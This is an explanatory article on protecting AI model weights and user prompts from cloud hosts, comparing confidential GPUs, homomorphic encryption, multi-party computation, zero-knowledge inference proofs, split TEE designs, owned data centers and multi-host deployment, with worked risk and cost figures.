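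Models too large for one chip run on several GPUs, and one of Nvidia's protected modes for this setup leaves the data sent over the links between GPUs unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data. It adds that the links use Nvidia's own technology, so equipment that can record the data may be hard to obtain. Newer GPUs can encrypt the links.

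### The risk across 5,000 servers

A small weakness in each server threatens weights much more than it threatens any single prompt. In an invented example, a developer runs its model on 5,000 servers, each of which holds the full weights. An attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking into any one of them, and success on one server does not affect the others. The chance of getting into at least one is

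1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The developer would have about a 99% chance of losing the weights, while a prompt sent to one randomly chosen server would face a 0.1% risk. To lower the risk to the weights to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk per server to about one in 500,000 or keep the weights on just ten servers.

A user's risk grows with each prompt they send. After 1,000 prompts, each sent to a random server, the chance that at least one has reached a compromised server is about 60%. The example also assumes that the attacker can't influence the routing. An attacker who could direct one person's prompts to a compromised machine would see all of them.

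The largest models are split across machines, which makes their weights harder to steal. If each copy occupies eight servers, the 5,000 servers hold 625 copies, and breaking into one server yields only an eighth of the model. The attacker needs all eight parts, though they can come from different copies. The chance of getting any one part is 1 − 0.999⁶²⁵, or about 46%, and the chance of getting all eight is 0.46⁸, or about 0.2%. A prompt passes through eight servers instead of one, so its risk of exposure rises to about 0.8% if the data on any one of them is enough to reconstruct it.

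That improvement disappears if a break-in lets the attacker forge an attestation. The key server would then release the key to the complete weights, and one compromised server out of 5,000 would again be enough to obtain them.

The assumption of independence fits technicians who act alone and intruders who get into one machine at a time, but not a flaw that affects every server of the same type or a decision by the host's executives. The executives could choose one server and keep trying until the attack worked, so the developer would gain little from having secured the other 4,999.

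## Can a developer avoid relying on the host's honesty?

A developer can rely less on its host by using cryptography, by dividing the work between protected and ordinary hardware, or by controlling the building and the machines. Cryptography can hide a prompt from the company that runs the server, but in late 2026 producing one token this way still takes seconds to minutes, even with models far smaller than the leading ones. Most of these systems also leave the weights readable on the server, because their designers aimed to protect users. A developer that wants to keep its weights from a host still has to rely mainly on TEEs or its own data centers.

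### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers and return a result that only the holder of the key can read. In a toy version, the user picks a secret key, 101, and encrypts each number by adding a random multiple of 101. A 3 becomes 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and a 2 becomes 2 + 4 × 101 = 406. The host multiplies these without knowing the key and gets 288,260. The user divides that by 101 and keeps the remainder, 6, which is 3 × 2.

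Anyone who guessed a few of the original numbers could work out this key, so real schemes also add small random errors. The errors grow with every multiplication and would eventually make the answer useless. To prevent this, the host must regularly use "bootstrapping", a slow procedure that refreshes a number while it stays encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reduced the number of bootstraps for each new token on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights, from 11,751 to 1,072, and the time fell from 4,715 seconds to 544.

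Processing a prompt is the faster part. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-weight model on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 21.6 seconds on eight workstation GPUs. None of these times includes writing a reply.

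*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds for each token of the reply on a GPU, again with Llama 3 8B. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token on an A100. The ROSETTA team's own implementation of Cachemir's method took 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token, so the results depend heavily on the implementation and hardware. A 200-token reply would take about five and a half hours at 100 seconds a token, and more than 17 hours at ROSETTA's best speed. An ordinary GPU can generate the same reply in a few seconds.

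Homomorphic encryption would hide the lawyer's contract from the host, but in these designs the host would have the whole model. Yu and colleagues assume that the server holds the weights unencrypted, and Fan and colleagues state that their design doesn't protect the weights. A developer could encrypt its weights as well, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. The user and the developer would also need a way to decrypt the answer without revealing their secrets to each other.

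### Splitting secrets between companies

Multi-party computation divides each secret among several machines. To hide a 2, the user's software could send 9 to one server and −7 to another. The servers multiply their shares by a model weight, 3, and return 27 and −21. The user adds these and gets 6, which is 2 × 3. If the software picks the shares at random from a large enough range, neither share alone reveals anything about the 2.

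The developer can split the weights in the same way, but the servers then have to exchange disguised values and use up random numbers that someone has prepared in advance. If the developer rented one server from Amazon and the other from Google, neither company would have a usable copy of the model. The protection would fail if the two companies combined their shares, or if an intruder or a government got into both servers. The developer would still need at least one of the two hosts to be honest.

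*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both. The designers of 55 of them assumed that every participant follows the instructions, though it may try to learn from what it sees. Forty-nine of the systems protect both the prompt and the model, but "model privacy" in this field means hiding the weights from the user, and the company that runs the server often has them already.

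*FuseFSS* (2026) reports one of the fastest recent results. With one GPU for each of two servers, a single pass through Llama 3.1 8B, which produces one new token, took 6.2 seconds for 16 tokens of input and 10.6 seconds for 64. Each pass also used up 83 to 160 gigabytes of keys, which a trusted party had to prepare beforehand. Putting the servers in different companies' buildings would slow this down. For BERT-base, a much smaller model, the team measured 1.1 seconds and estimated that a long-distance connection would raise this to 9.9 seconds.

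Das and colleagues found that the largest model in a conventional system of this kind has had 13 billion weights since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They used published results to project the time per token for larger models:

| Method | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, not counting key preparation | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
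| Three servers | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| User and one server | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one request | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Ordinary inference with a 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so all these methods are at least thousands of times slower. The projections assume today's methods, and the one in the last row already looks pessimistic, since *ROSETTA* and *Cachemir* are much faster at 8 billion weights. But the two-server method would still need about 1.4 terabytes of new keys for each pass through a 70-billion-weight model, which would take 20 minutes to send over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second connection. Users also can't add this protection themselves, because the provider has to run the protocol, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out.

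### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. It could expose a swapped model or altered weights without a TEE, and the person checking it would not need a copy of the weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The host, acting as the prover, writes out the model's whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. It then answers random challenges to show that the equations hold, and would almost certainly fail if it had changed the calculation. A technique called sumcheck tests a claim about a very long sum by halving the number of terms in each round, so a sum of a billion products takes about 30 rounds.

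Zero knowledge means whoever checks the proof learns nothing about the hidden data, but the machine that makes the proof needs the weights, the prompt and every intermediate value. So a host could supply a valid proof with every reply and still copy the model and read the contract.

Proving has become much faster:

| Prover | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 2.6 |
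| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 |
| Anthropic's FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | One H100 | 111 |

The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, and the other two come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The figures cover tokens in both the prompt and the reply. The provers offer different guarantees. Maverick also needs less computation than its size suggests, because it uses only 16 billion of its weights for each token.

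Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to do it, and a proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. That is cheap for a law firm checking one important contract, but expensive for a whole service. The example service from earlier, which produces 5 million tokens a second on 10,000 accelerators, would need about 45,000 H100s to prove all its replies at FlashProve's speed, or about 900 to prove a random 2%. Because random checks would leave most of a customer's replies unproved, customers who feared targeted tampering could pay for proofs of all their own replies.

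The proofs have other limits. Sable's proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, so the host must serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's first choice of next token matched the usual version's at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights from the checker, but by default each proof covers only one token, and FlashProve can't detect when a host cuts a reply short.

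A proof method that needs less computation may expose some of the model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the proof method zkLLM at 388.3 seconds for one run of Llama 2 7B. The paper's own method commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The proof has to include the weights on that path, so the developer of a closed model would gradually disclose its weights.

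### Sharing the work with an ordinary GPU

Running a large model entirely in a TEE on the main processor is slow, so split designs keep the private text in the TEE and send disguised data to an ordinary GPU for the heavy multiplications.

Huang and colleagues call their version Talaria. The user controls a TEE in the cloud, while the provider's GPU holds the weights. Before sending a table of hidden states *E* to the GPU, the TEE adds a secret mask *M*. The GPU multiplies the result by the weights *W*, and the TEE removes the effect of the mask:

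(*E* + *M*)*W* − *MW* = *EW*

If the hidden value is 2, the mask is 5 and the weight is 3, the GPU receives 7 and returns 21. The TEE subtracts 15 and gets 6. It doesn't need the weight to do this because it builds every mask from a fixed set of base values, which the GPU multiplied by the weights during setup.

In the team's tests on models with up to 70 billion weights, Talaria cut the share of tokens an attacker could reconstruct from more than 97.5% to an average of 1.34% for prompts and 1.25% for replies. The models' answers did not change.

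The published equations suggest that a host could do better than 1.34%. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 9) and the only base value is (1, 1). If the TEE multiplies the base by a secret 5 and adds the result to the hidden state, the GPU receives (7, 14). The host doesn't know the 5, but it knows that the mask added the same amount to both numbers, so it can tell that the original numbers also differ by 7. Talaria uses more base values, but fewer than there are numbers in a hidden state, and the host knows them all. The mask therefore leaves some combinations of the hidden numbers unchanged. A host with the weights could compare these combinations with the values that each possible token would produce, much as Thomas and colleagues did with unmasked hidden states. Huang and colleagues tested three existing attacks, none designed to exploit this.

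SpliTEE, by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way but hides the data with random noise. It sets the amount of noise using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the noisy data can reveal about the original. Too much noise would ruin the answers because rounding would wipe out the small values hidden in it, so the team kept the noise low enough to avoid this. On models with 3 and 4 billion weights, SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running everything in an Intel TEE. An attacker who knew the method learned no more about a prompt than they could have learned from an unrelated one.

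In both designs, the adversary is an "honest-but-curious" provider, which runs the protocol correctly but studies whatever it can see. Neither design covers a provider that tampers with the protocol. Both also leave the weights readable on the provider's GPU, so they would protect a user from the host but not protect the developer.

Split designs also still slow the model down. *SecureInfer* (2025), another design of this type, took 2.06 times as long as a GPU alone. Chrapek and colleagues found that an H100 in confidential mode loses only 4% to 8% of its speed. This mode can protect the weights too, so splitting makes more sense on accelerators without it.

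### Owning or guarding the machines

A developer that owns its data centers can keep rivals' staff away from its models, as Google does when it runs Gemini on its own machines. No outside company can then copy the memory or end the lease. The main obstacle is money. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion. The $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 would cover about 1% of that. Even Google, which owns far more data centers than Anthropic, rents extra capacity from SpaceX.

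A developer that owns its data center still depends on chip makers' firmware and on contractors, and governments can still demand access. The developer's own employees are also a risk, as Linwei Ding's theft from Google showed. Ownership does mean that users have to trust one company instead of two.

Many projects, like the Anthropic Direct sites, are only partly under the developer's control. In November 2025, Anthropic also announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a cloud company. A developer could put its own guards and technicians on such sites to seal the racks, destroy old disks and watch whenever anyone opens a server.

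Guards cost little compared with computing. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so ten posts would need 50 guards. At $100,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year. Anthropic's rent to SpaceX at the full rate is about $37 billion a year. Getting the host's consent would probably be harder than paying for the guards, particularly in buildings that many customers share.

Guards would make it much harder to install an interposer, but they can't see a hypervisor copying memory. Guards are most useful where the developer rents a whole site and runs the lowest layers of software itself. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, which would suit this arrangement, but the published terms don't specify who guards the servers or runs that software.

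### Using several hosts

Spreading work over several hosts protects a developer from losing its service, but every host that runs the full model needs a copy of the weights. Anthropic has agreements with at least eight hosts and OpenAI with at least six. Suppose a developer divides its work equally among eight, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of stealing or losing the weights:

| | One host | Eight hosts |
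|---|---|---|
| Capacity lost if one host withdraws | 100% | 12.5% |
| Chance per year that the weights leak | 1% | 7.7% |
| Companies that can read a given prompt | One | One, but the user may not know which |

The developer can reduce the risk by running its newest, most valuable models only on its own sites or those of its most trusted hosts, and using other hosts for older and smaller models. A thief would gain less from those, and the developer could still move some work if a host withdrew.

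Commercial pressure pushes developers to run their models on competitors' clouds. If each of the three big American clouds runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, three of OpenAI's competitors have the weights. If Anthropic kept its best model away from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX because they are competitors, it could run that model only on its own sites and with the hosts that make up the other 18% of its cloud commitments.

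A developer could also give each of two hosts half of a model's layers, so that neither had a complete copy. The hosts would have to exchange hidden states for every token, which would slow replies. Each host could use that traffic to train substitutes for the layers it lacked, though this would take far more work than copying a file.

### What each route costs

| Route | What it hides | From whom | Cost |
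|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts and answers, but usually not weights | The company running the server | Minutes per token with 8 billion weights |
| Multi-party computation on two servers | Prompts and answers, and weights if the developer splits them | Each server's owner, unless the two cooperate | 6 to 11 seconds per token with 8 billion weights, plus 83 to 160 gigabytes of keys |
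| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, while exposing changes to the model | The person checking the proof, but not the host | Dozens of times the work of ordinary inference |
| Talaria and SpliTEE | Prompts and answers, but not weights | A provider that follows the protocol | Slower than an ordinary GPU, and still dependent on a TEE |
| GPU in confidential mode | Prompts, answers and weights | The host, unless it breaks the hardware's protection | 4% to 8% of speed on an H100 |
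| Developer-owned data center | Prompts, answers, weights and business data | Outside hosts, but not the developer's own staff | $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt |
| Developer's guards on a leased site | Weights and prompts, from physical attacks only | The host's technicians and visitors | Millions of dollars a year, and the host's consent |
| Several hosts | Part of the traffic and business data | Each host | Another copy of the weights at every host |
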